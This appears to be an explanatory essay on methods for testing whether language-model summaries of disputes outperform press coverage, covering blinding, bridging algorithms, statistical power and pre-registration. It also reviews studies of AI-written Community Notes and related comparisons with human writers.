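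To check whether the blinding worked, the tester can ask judges, after they have scored the accounts, which one they think a model wrote. If about half are right, they were guessing. If 80 per cent are right, their scores may reflect their opinion of AI. Comparing the scores of judges who guessed correctly and incorrectly gives some idea of how much that opinion affected the results, but judges may also guess "human" for whichever account they liked better.

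The main remedy is to rewrite both accounts in one house style, with the same length, headings and sentence structure. An editor, or a model that neither wrote nor will judge either account, should do this. If only the summary were rewritten, any damage from the rewriting would affect only the summary.

Rewriting can alter the facts, even when the model is told not to. Feroz and Kunst told their model to preserve all the facts when it softened the headlines, but 87 conservative readers who compared the versions side by side reported a change in the factual claims in 24 per cent of judgements. A freer rewrite in the same research turned a headline calling a Trump policy "a license to discriminate" into one about a stance "viewed as permitting discrimination", which reported the accusation instead of making it.

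The tester should split each account into atomic claims before and after it is rewritten, and have two people compare the lists for claims that have appeared, disappeared, or changed in strength or attribution. An editor should then correct the rewritten version, and the same two people should check it again before any judge sees it.

A house style does not stop an LLM judge from favouring its own work. Mahbub and Feng found that replacing two words in a judge's answer with synonyms reduced the judge's self-preference. But self-preference rose when they had each judge paraphrase the rival answer into its own style, which they had expected to reduce it further. With the differences in style gone, the judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with.

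The rewriting also removes loaded words and emphasis, which are part of what readers need to judge. One group of judges should therefore score the original accounts and another the rewritten ones. If the model's summary outscores the press coverage only in the first group, its advantage probably comes from its prose rather than its content.

### Bridging

If most of the readers on a panel support the closure, an average of their scores will favour an account that supports it too. *Bridging* instead rewards texts that win approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, where users of X write notes correcting misleading posts and other users rate the notes. Wojcik and colleagues, who developed the method at Twitter, predicted each rating with this formula:

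*predicted rating = general mean + rater's leniency + text's quality + (rater's viewpoint × text's slant)*

The general mean is how favourable ratings are overall. Leniency is how much more generous than average a rater is. The rater's viewpoint and the text's slant are positions on one scale, which in the high street example might run from opponents (negative) to supporters (positive). Multiplying them raises the prediction when both lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions. Quality is the appeal that the other terms don't account for, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

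A rating of 1 means "fair" and 0 means "unfair". Suppose the general mean is 0.5, every rater has a leniency of 0, and supporters have a viewpoint of +1 and opponents −1.

| Invented values | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Slant | 0 | 0.4 |
| Supporter's predicted rating | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| Opponent's predicted rating | 0.5 + 0.3 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
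| Average for 80 supporters and 20 opponents | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Text B has the higher average because supporters outnumber opponents on the panel, but Text A has the higher quality. If one supporter were 0.2 stricter than everyone else, the model would predict a rating of 0.6 from that person for Text A and attribute the lower rating to strictness rather than to the text.

In practice, the software has only the ratings and must estimate everything else. It starts with rough values and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings, while penalising large values. In the 2022 version, the penalty on the mean, leniency and quality was five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint and slant. The software therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint, and a text gets a high quality score only if people with different viewpoints rate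 it well. A note needed a quality score of at least 0.40 to appear, so neither text in the example would have qualified.

When Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users, Republicans found the notes chosen this way about 10 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats found them about three points more helpful.

A test of news accounts would have far fewer ratings than X has, and someone's view of a road closure may not predict their view of a school merger. It would be simpler to ask readers which side they are on, average each side's ratings separately, and use the lower average as the text's score. Text A would then score 0.8 and Text B 0.2.

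Agreement across camps does not prove that a text is true. In the invented town, both camps could accept an account that repeats the council's traffic count even if the count is wrong. Accurate statements can also fail to win agreement. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that users never saw 74 per cent of the accurate notes on the 2024 US presidential election. Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) cites early research suggesting that Community Notes can be about as accurate as professional fact-checkers.

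Bridging also misses any division that the scale does not measure. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the Community Notes model to 213 million ratings and found that raters divided along a second scale as well as the left-right one. The researchers interpret this second scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 72 per cent of those with the least disagreement on the second scale, but only 12 per cent of those with the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. In the invented town, trust in the council could divide readers similarly, so the tester should ask about that as well as about the closure.

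### How many debates to compare

Some debates are harder to describe than others, whoever is writing, so the tester should subtract the article's score from the summary's for each debate and average the differences. Suppose that over 60 debates the summaries' coverage is 0.04 higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary from debate to debate) of 0.12. These results, and those in the examples below, are invented.

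- Standard error = 0.12 ÷ √60 = 0.0155
- 95% interval = 0.04 ± 2.00 × 0.0155 = about 0.01 to 0.07

If the tester repeated the study many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average difference. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the summaries' lead. But the true lead could be as small as 0.01, which few readers would notice.

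The tester should work out the number of debates before starting. A common target is 80 per cent *power*, meaning an 80 per cent chance that the interval will exclude zero if the true difference is the size the tester expects:

*Debates needed* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ expected difference)²

With the same figures, the test needs (2.8 × 0.12 ÷ 0.04)², or about 71 debates. A test with 60 would have roughly 73 per cent power. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many debates, about 283. The tester has to estimate the standard deviation from a small pilot and should leave the pilot's debates out of the main results.

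### Repeated runs, several articles and shared judges

Because a model's summaries of the same thread can vary, the tester should run it several times on each debate, perhaps five, and average the scores before subtracting the article's score. With 60 debates, this gives 300 runs but only 60 independent results, because the five runs on each debate describe the same dispute. Treating all 300 as independent would shrink the interval to about 0.03 to 0.05 and make the result look far more certain than it is.

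Repeated runs still help. The standard deviation of 0.12 corresponds to a variance (its square) of 0.0144. Suppose 0.0044 of that comes from differences between runs. Averaging five runs cuts this part to about 0.0009, which reduces the number of debates needed from 71 to 54. More runs could not reduce the remaining 0.0100, which comes from everything else, including real differences between debates. The tester should also report the worst run for each debate, because an ordinary user usually gets only one summary.

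If a debate has several articles, the tester should average their scores too, so that each debate counts once. Otherwise one debate with 12 articles could outweigh ten debates with one each. Using only the best article would instead test whether the model can beat the best coverage available. The same newspaper or reporter can also cover several debates. Repeating the analysis with each newspaper left out in turn would show whether one weak newspaper produced the result.

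Judges create similar links between scores, because a strict judge lowers every score they give. To account for this, Li and Bakker's study of AI-written Community Notes used a *mixed model*, which estimates the effect of the writer while allowing for differences in how strict raters are and how good each note is. They also repeated the comparison using only people who had rated every note on the same post.

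Having the same judge read both accounts makes the comparison fairer, but as Li and Bakker also point out, the judge may learn something from the first account that changes their view of the second. For example, a judge who has just read about blocked ambulances in the summary will notice that the article leaves them out. Half the judges should therefore read the article first and half the summary, and the tester should check whether the result still holds using only each judge's rating of the first account they read.

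### Reporting each measure and fixing the rule in advance

The tester should report accuracy, faithfulness, grounding, coverage and balance as separate scores. If the summary led by 0.05 on coverage, trailed by 0.05 on accuracy and tied on the rest, an equally weighted total would show a tie and hide both differences. Separate scores also match the separate claims people make for these summaries.

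Using five measures also makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. If articles and summaries were equal on all five, and the measures were independent, the chance that at least one 95 per cent interval would exclude zero would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. A simple correction is to use 99 per cent intervals for all five. The coverage interval would then run from just below zero to 0.08, and the summary's lead would no longer be clear. If the tester had named coverage as the single main measure beforehand, they could keep its 95 per cent interval.

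These choices can decide the outcome, so the tester should make them before seeing any scores. Brand and colleagues registered both of their pass rules in advance. Under one rule, 32 per cent of the vegans' imitations passed, and under the other, 71 per cent did, so researchers who chose a rule afterwards could have reported either figure.

For each measure, the tester might decide that a difference below 0.02 is too small to matter, and write down four possible verdicts, with positive numbers favouring the summary:

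- *Better*: the whole interval is above 0.02.
- *Worse*: the whole interval is below −0.02.
- *About equal*: the whole interval is between −0.02 and 0.02.
- *Undecided*: anything else.

Under this rule, the invented coverage result of 0.01 to 0.07 is undecided, although it excludes zero. If the true lead is 0.04, the tester would need about 283 debates to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching the verdict "better", because the lead is only 0.02 above the threshold.

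The written rule should also specify the model and its settings, the balance standard, the grounds for excluding a debate, and the date when collection stops. The stopping date matters because a tester who keeps adding debates until an interval excludes zero is much more likely to find a difference that isn't there. The rule should also define what would justify the headline claim that the summary is "better than the press". One reasonable condition is a verdict of "better" on the main measure and at least "about equal" on accuracy, so that a summary doesn't qualify by reporting more arguments while getting more facts wrong.

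## What the closest existing comparisons found

No published study appears to have compared model summaries of discussions with press articles about the same disputes. The closest evidence comes from Community Notes on X, where language models began writing notes alongside volunteers in September 2025. The same users rate the models' notes and the volunteers' notes. A few other studies compare models with press officers or Wikipedia's editors.

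A note is narrower in scope than a news article. It explains in a sentence or two what is wrong with one post, and it doesn't have to describe both sides of a dispute. But its writer, like a fair reporter, still has to find evidence, state it neutrally and satisfy readers who disagree with each other.

### A field test on X

Li and Bakker ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. X supplied posts that enough users had flagged as potentially misleading. For each post, Grok searched the web and X for evidence and read the top replies, partly to check whether people were treating the post as a joke. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one in under 280 characters with at least one link. The system wrote no note for about 36 per cent of the posts, usually because it classed them as unlikely to mislead anyone.

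It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts. 42,521 people gave these notes 108,169 ratings. Li and Bakker scored each rating as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful".

Raters of every political leaning were more likely to call the model's notes helpful:

| Raters | "Helpful" ratings for the model's notes | "Helpful" ratings for volunteers' notes |
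|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The researchers also estimated how the model's lead changes with a rater's politics. Their results give this formula:

*model's lead = 0.104 − 0.087v − 0.190v²*

Here *v* is the rater's viewpoint, which X's software infers from past ratings. It is negative on the left, 0 at the centre and positive on the right. Centrist raters gave volunteers' notes about 0.79 on average and the model's notes about 0.10 more. The model's lead is still 0.10 at a viewpoint of −0.5 but only 0.01 at +0.5, and from about +0.55 the formula predicts that raters will prefer the volunteers' notes. The table shows a clearer lead on the right, probably because it weights all notes equally, regardless of how many ratings each received. The size of the lead among right-leaning raters is therefore uncertain.

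The choice of posts does not explain the overall result. When Li and Bakker used only the 814 posts on which both the model and volunteers had written, the lead at the centre was still 0.096.

The model's lead is much harder to see when the same person rates both a model's note and a volunteer's note on a post. Raters gave the two notes the same rating in 71 per cent of these comparisons, rated the model's higher in 16 per cent and rated the volunteer's higher in 13 per cent.

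Li and Bakker then recalculated the notes' scores with X's bridging method, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree. They used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes averaged 0.21 and the volunteers' 0.18. After allowing for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

The way notes are counted can change whether the model's notes or the volunteers' notes score higher. Li and Bakker used X's original scores to compare each of the model's notes with every volunteer's note on the same post, and the model's note scored higher in 52 per cent of pairs. The figure fell to 46 per cent when each post counted equally, however many notes it had, though neither figure is clearly different from 50 per cent.

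The test was not blind, because X labelled the model's notes as AI-written. Some raters may have marked them down for that, and others may have trusted them more. The test also compared the model with volunteers rather than reporters. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, contributors need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, and they earn the right to write notes by rating other people's. Doing better than these volunteers does not show that the model would do better than a journalist who can interview people and has an editor.

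### Why X displayed fewer of the model's notes

Although raters liked the model's notes better, X displayed 13 per cent of them publicly, compared with 18 per cent of the volunteers' notes. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. Volunteers can write a note as soon as they see a post, but AI writers have to wait until enough users have flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, volunteers had written 66 per cent of theirs before the model's note appeared.

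Late notes get less attention. The model's notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the volunteers' notes, and X's method pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 28 per cent of the model's and 27 per cent of the volunteers'. Among notes written within an hour of each other, it displayed 22 per cent of the model's and 23 per cent of the volunteers'. Timing therefore seems to explain why X displayed a smaller share of the model's notes overall, but accounting for it only brings the model level with the volunteers.

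The display rates look very different in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street Institute. It covers every AI account that wrote notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0 per cent of the 31,464 notes these 24 accounts wrote, compared with 8.9 per cent of notes by people.

However, the AI and human notes in that comparison were written about different posts. AI writers can only write notes saying that a post is misleading, while about 18 per cent of human notes say that a post is not misleading. People also write many notes about cryptocurrency spam, which AI writers largely ignore. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, volunteers' notes reached the public 18 per cent of the time, twice the general rate for human notes. Much of the AI accounts' apparent advantage may therefore come from which posts they write about.

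### What raters liked about the model's notes

Raters on X can attach tags to explain their ratings. Li and Bakker compared the tags on posts that had both a model's note and a volunteer's. Raters praised the sources in the model's notes in 58 per cent of favourable or mixed ratings, compared with 51 per cent for the volunteers' notes. They tagged the model's notes as argumentative or biased in 15 per cent of unfavourable or mixed ratings, compared with 22 per cent for the volunteers'.

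Raters tagged the model's notes as incorrect in 24 per cent of unfavourable or mixed ratings, and the volunteers' notes in 23 per cent, so the field study is not evidence that the model gets more facts right. It does support the claim that a model can write in a way that people with different politics find fair and well sourced.

Raters were more likely to say that the model's note wasn't needed (37 per cent against 26), often when the model had taken a joke, satire or a personal opinion as a factual claim. Grok had made the same kind of mistake with the basketball fans' "bricks", but this system made it even though it had been instructed to look for signs of joking in the replies.

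The model's sources also complicate the case for replacing the press with summaries of posts. The model cited Reuters in 7.7 per cent of its notes, compared with 1.6 per cent for volunteers. It cited posts on X in 4.2 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent for volunteers. So the notes that raters considered better sourced relied more on professional reporting. R Street Institute found that AI writers in general also favour news organisations and fact-checkers, and concluded that they depend on people's research.

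Li and Bakker found the largest estimated lead, 0.17, on posts about health and medicine, where authoritative sources are plentiful. A small local dispute would offer a model fewer such sources. On posts about AI-generated content, which often require specialised detection tools, the lead was only 0.03 and could have been due to chance.

The ratings also leave out posts for which the model found too little evidence to write a note. Volunteers later wrote notes on 45 per cent of those posts, and X displayed a human note on 12 per cent. Volunteers wrote notes on 94 per cent of the sports posts in this group. Some volunteers may have had local knowledge or found evidence that appeared later. Either way, comparing only finished notes leaves out cases where one writer found evidence that the other could not.

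### Notes made from a community's own contributions

Supernotes, an earlier system that Bakker helped to design, works from notes that volunteers have already written, whereas Li and Bakker's system did most of its own research. A model reads the post and the existing notes, then writes many merged versions. Software predicts how a panel of raters with different views would respond to each version, applies X's bridging method to the predictions, and selects the version with the best result. In the designers' own experiment, published in 2025, participants preferred the merged note to the best existing one about three-quarters of the time.

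Asking a model to merge people's notes may not be enough to produce that advantage. *GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested a simplified version of Supernotes without the simulated panel. Its merged notes scored 3.14 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.36 for notes by volunteers, and were less likely to include all the necessary context. However, the simplified system had weaker material, because it could use only notes that X had not yet rated helpful, while the volunteers' notes in this test had already earned that rating.

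Supernotes also cannot work until someone has written a note, and 223 of the 488 posts in Singh and colleagues' test set had no unfinished notes to merge.

The system in *Commenotes* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a model summarising a forum thread because it starts with ordinary replies. The paper analyses 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts on X, using a dataset from an earlier study. A small language model picks out replies that dispute a post and give a reason or evidence, and a larger model then combines up to 300 of these into one note.

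The researchers compared the results with the human-written notes that X had displayed on 60 posts. Each of 144 participants saw 20 pairs of notes in random order, without being told that a model had written some of them, and chose the more helpful note in each pair. The last column below covers only pairs in which the participant had rated both notes fully helpful.

| Model | Preferred to the human note, all pairs | Preferred when both notes were helpful |
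|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 70.1% | 62.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 53.9% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2% | 41.1% |

Three of the four models beat the human notes overall. Only Grok-4 had a clear lead over the human notes that participants found fully helpful, and those results are based on fewer than 90 comparisons per model. Much of the models' advantage therefore came from cases where the human note was weak.

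Part of the difference between models may come from who judged them, because each participant saw notes by only one model. The group that judged Grok-4 gave the human notes 0.58 for helpfulness, while the group that judged Claude gave them 0.64. Most participants were Chinese, and the researchers supplied translations of the English posts and notes. These readers may have been less likely than X's users to notice a missing detail about American politics.

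All four models scored higher than people for addressing the key claims in a post. But this score doesn't measure coverage of a debate in the sense used for the high street. An average post received 277 replies in its first two hours, of which only 24 were fact-checks. The system discards the rest, including replies that defend the post. If the post were the council's announcement of the closure, the system would keep residents' corrections of the traffic figures and drop most of the argument about whether the closure was a good idea.

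The system also depends on a crowd already making corrections. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 124 newer posts, and it could not write a note for 40 of them, including 26 of the 49 that had no human note. Their comparison with people included only posts with at least 30 replies in the first two hours and excluded those where the system had failed. When the system works, its advantage is speed, since it can produce a note after two hours, while volunteers in the data took a median of 9.7 hours to propose one.

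The volunteers could research a post however they liked, while the model had only the replies, so the experiment, unlike a two-by-two design, cannot separate the effect of the writer from that of the material. A condition in which people wrote from the same 24 replies would have been useful.

### Checking accuracy as well as helpfulness

Singh and colleagues asked two evaluators to check facts and sources as well as rate helpfulness, because readers can find a well-written note helpful even if it is wrong. Each evaluator judged notes on 50 political posts, so together they covered 100 posts and 400 notes.

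The system tested, GitSearch, has a model list what is missing or disputed in a post and in any unfinished notes on it. It then searches the web for those points and writes a note using only what it finds. The evaluators preferred its notes to the volunteers' in 69 per cent of comparisons and rated them 3.87 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 3.36 for the volunteers' notes.

GitSearch scored 0.99 for factual accuracy and the volunteers 0.94, a difference that could be due to chance. GitSearch scored clearly higher for context, at 0.87 compared with the volunteers' 0.69. This may be because volunteers sometimes stop after correcting the central error, whereas a model can easily search for background too.

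The procedure seems to matter more than the model. With an ordinary web search, the same model scored 3.44 for helpfulness, only slightly above the volunteers. Testers should therefore report how they used a model as well as which one they used.

Hindsight may have helped GitSearch too. Volunteers usually write within hours of a post, but the researchers ran the system later, when more evidence was online. A model acting as judge gave higher helpfulness scores to notes on posts from May 2025 than to notes on posts from the next three months. This is consistent with a hindsight advantage, although the May topics may also have been easier.

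*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) also reports that models wrote more accurate and balanced notes than people. But Singh and colleagues explain that its system, CrowdNotes+, searches for evidence using links that human contributors found, so the result supports using models with volunteers more than it supports replacing them.

### Press officers and ChatGPT summarising the same papers

The press office of the journal Science tested whether ChatGPT could write summaries of research papers for journalists in the team's own style. Professional writers and the model worked from the same text. *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* (Eisenstadt, 2025) reports that the test began in December 2023 and used ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot. The office concluded that ChatGPT's summaries did not meet the team's standards.

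Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the year-long test, explained the method to the science blog The Last Word on Nothing (*Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*). After a paper was published, the team gave it to ChatGPT with three prompts. One asked for a general summary, another asked for a version journalists could follow, and the third was based on the team's own template. The press officer who had already written about the paper then scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on how compelling they were and whether the team could use them.

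The judges were therefore comparing ChatGPT with their own work, and they knew which was which. Eisenstadt said the team chose them because they had read the papers. They would notice if a summary left out the sample size or the fact that the research was in mice. A colleague who had read the paper but hadn't summarised it could have noticed the same omissions and judged blind, though that would have taken more of the team's time.

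Some of the faults were errors regardless of the judges' taste. One paper found a correlation between children's body mass index and their later risk of schizophrenia. ChatGPT turned this into a causal claim by suggesting a headline that said childhood obesity increases the risk. Later models made similar errors. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported that six of the ten models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study systematically exaggerated what the papers said.

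Two other results are more relevant to threads, and the first is more encouraging than the second. ChatGPT did well on review articles and commentaries, which Eisenstadt explains by saying that their writers had already interpreted the research for readers. Most forum comments are also in plain language, so a model has less technical material to interpret. But when the team asked for one summary of two papers, ChatGPT concentrated on one of them, and a thread with 160 participants requires combining many more contributions.

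The test is old, and current models can handle far more text. But in Liu and colleagues' blind comparison, crowd workers also preferred human-written summaries to those of recent models given the same documents. These two losses are consistent with the models' successes on X's Community Notes, where they competed with brief notes by volunteers and could search for better sources. In both tests, the models and the human writers had the same documents, and in one test the human writers were professionals.

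### Encyclopedia articles

In 2024, researchers at FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, also compared a language-model system with Wikipedia. The system, PaperQA2, wrote articles about human genes from scientific papers. Experts checked statements from these articles and from Wikipedia's articles on the same genes without knowing where each statement came from, and found the system's articles more accurate on average.

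This was a blind check of individual statements, which is the right way to test accuracy. But what a gene does is mostly a question of fact that published papers can answer. The result does not show whether a model can describe a disagreement over values or recognise a false claim that many people in a thread repeat. Wikipedia's volunteers may also have spent little time on some of the genes.

In the Grokipedia study, four models rated xAI's encyclopedia as more biased than Wikipedia. The study did not score accuracy, and an encyclopedia could do well on bias and badly on accuracy, or the reverse.

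### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Human comparator | Same input? | Blind? | Measure | Result | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | Volunteers on X | No | No | Helpfulness, 0 to 1 | Model 0.10 higher among centrist raters | Independent check of accuracy; reporters |
| R Street Institute | All volunteers on X | No | No | Share of notes displayed | AI 18.0%, people 8.9% | Notes on the same posts |
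| Supernotes | Best existing note by a volunteer | No | Unclear | Preference | Merged note preferred about three-quarters of the time | Raw threads; reporters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Notes that X displayed | No | Yes | Preference | Models preferred in 49% to 70% of pairs | Accuracy; both sides of a dispute |
| Singh and colleagues | Notes that X rated helpful | No | Unclear | Preference, with fact checks | GitSearch preferred in 69% of pairs; no clear difference in accuracy | Writing without hindsight; threads |
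| Eisenstadt | Science's press officers | Yes | No | Suitability for the press service | ChatGPT did not meet the standard | Current models; disputes |
| Liu and colleagues | People writing summaries | Yes | Yes | Ranking | Human summary ranked above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases | Threads; gathering information |
| PaperQA2 | Wikipedia's editors | No | Yes | Accuracy of statements | Model more accurate on average | Disputes over values; reporters |
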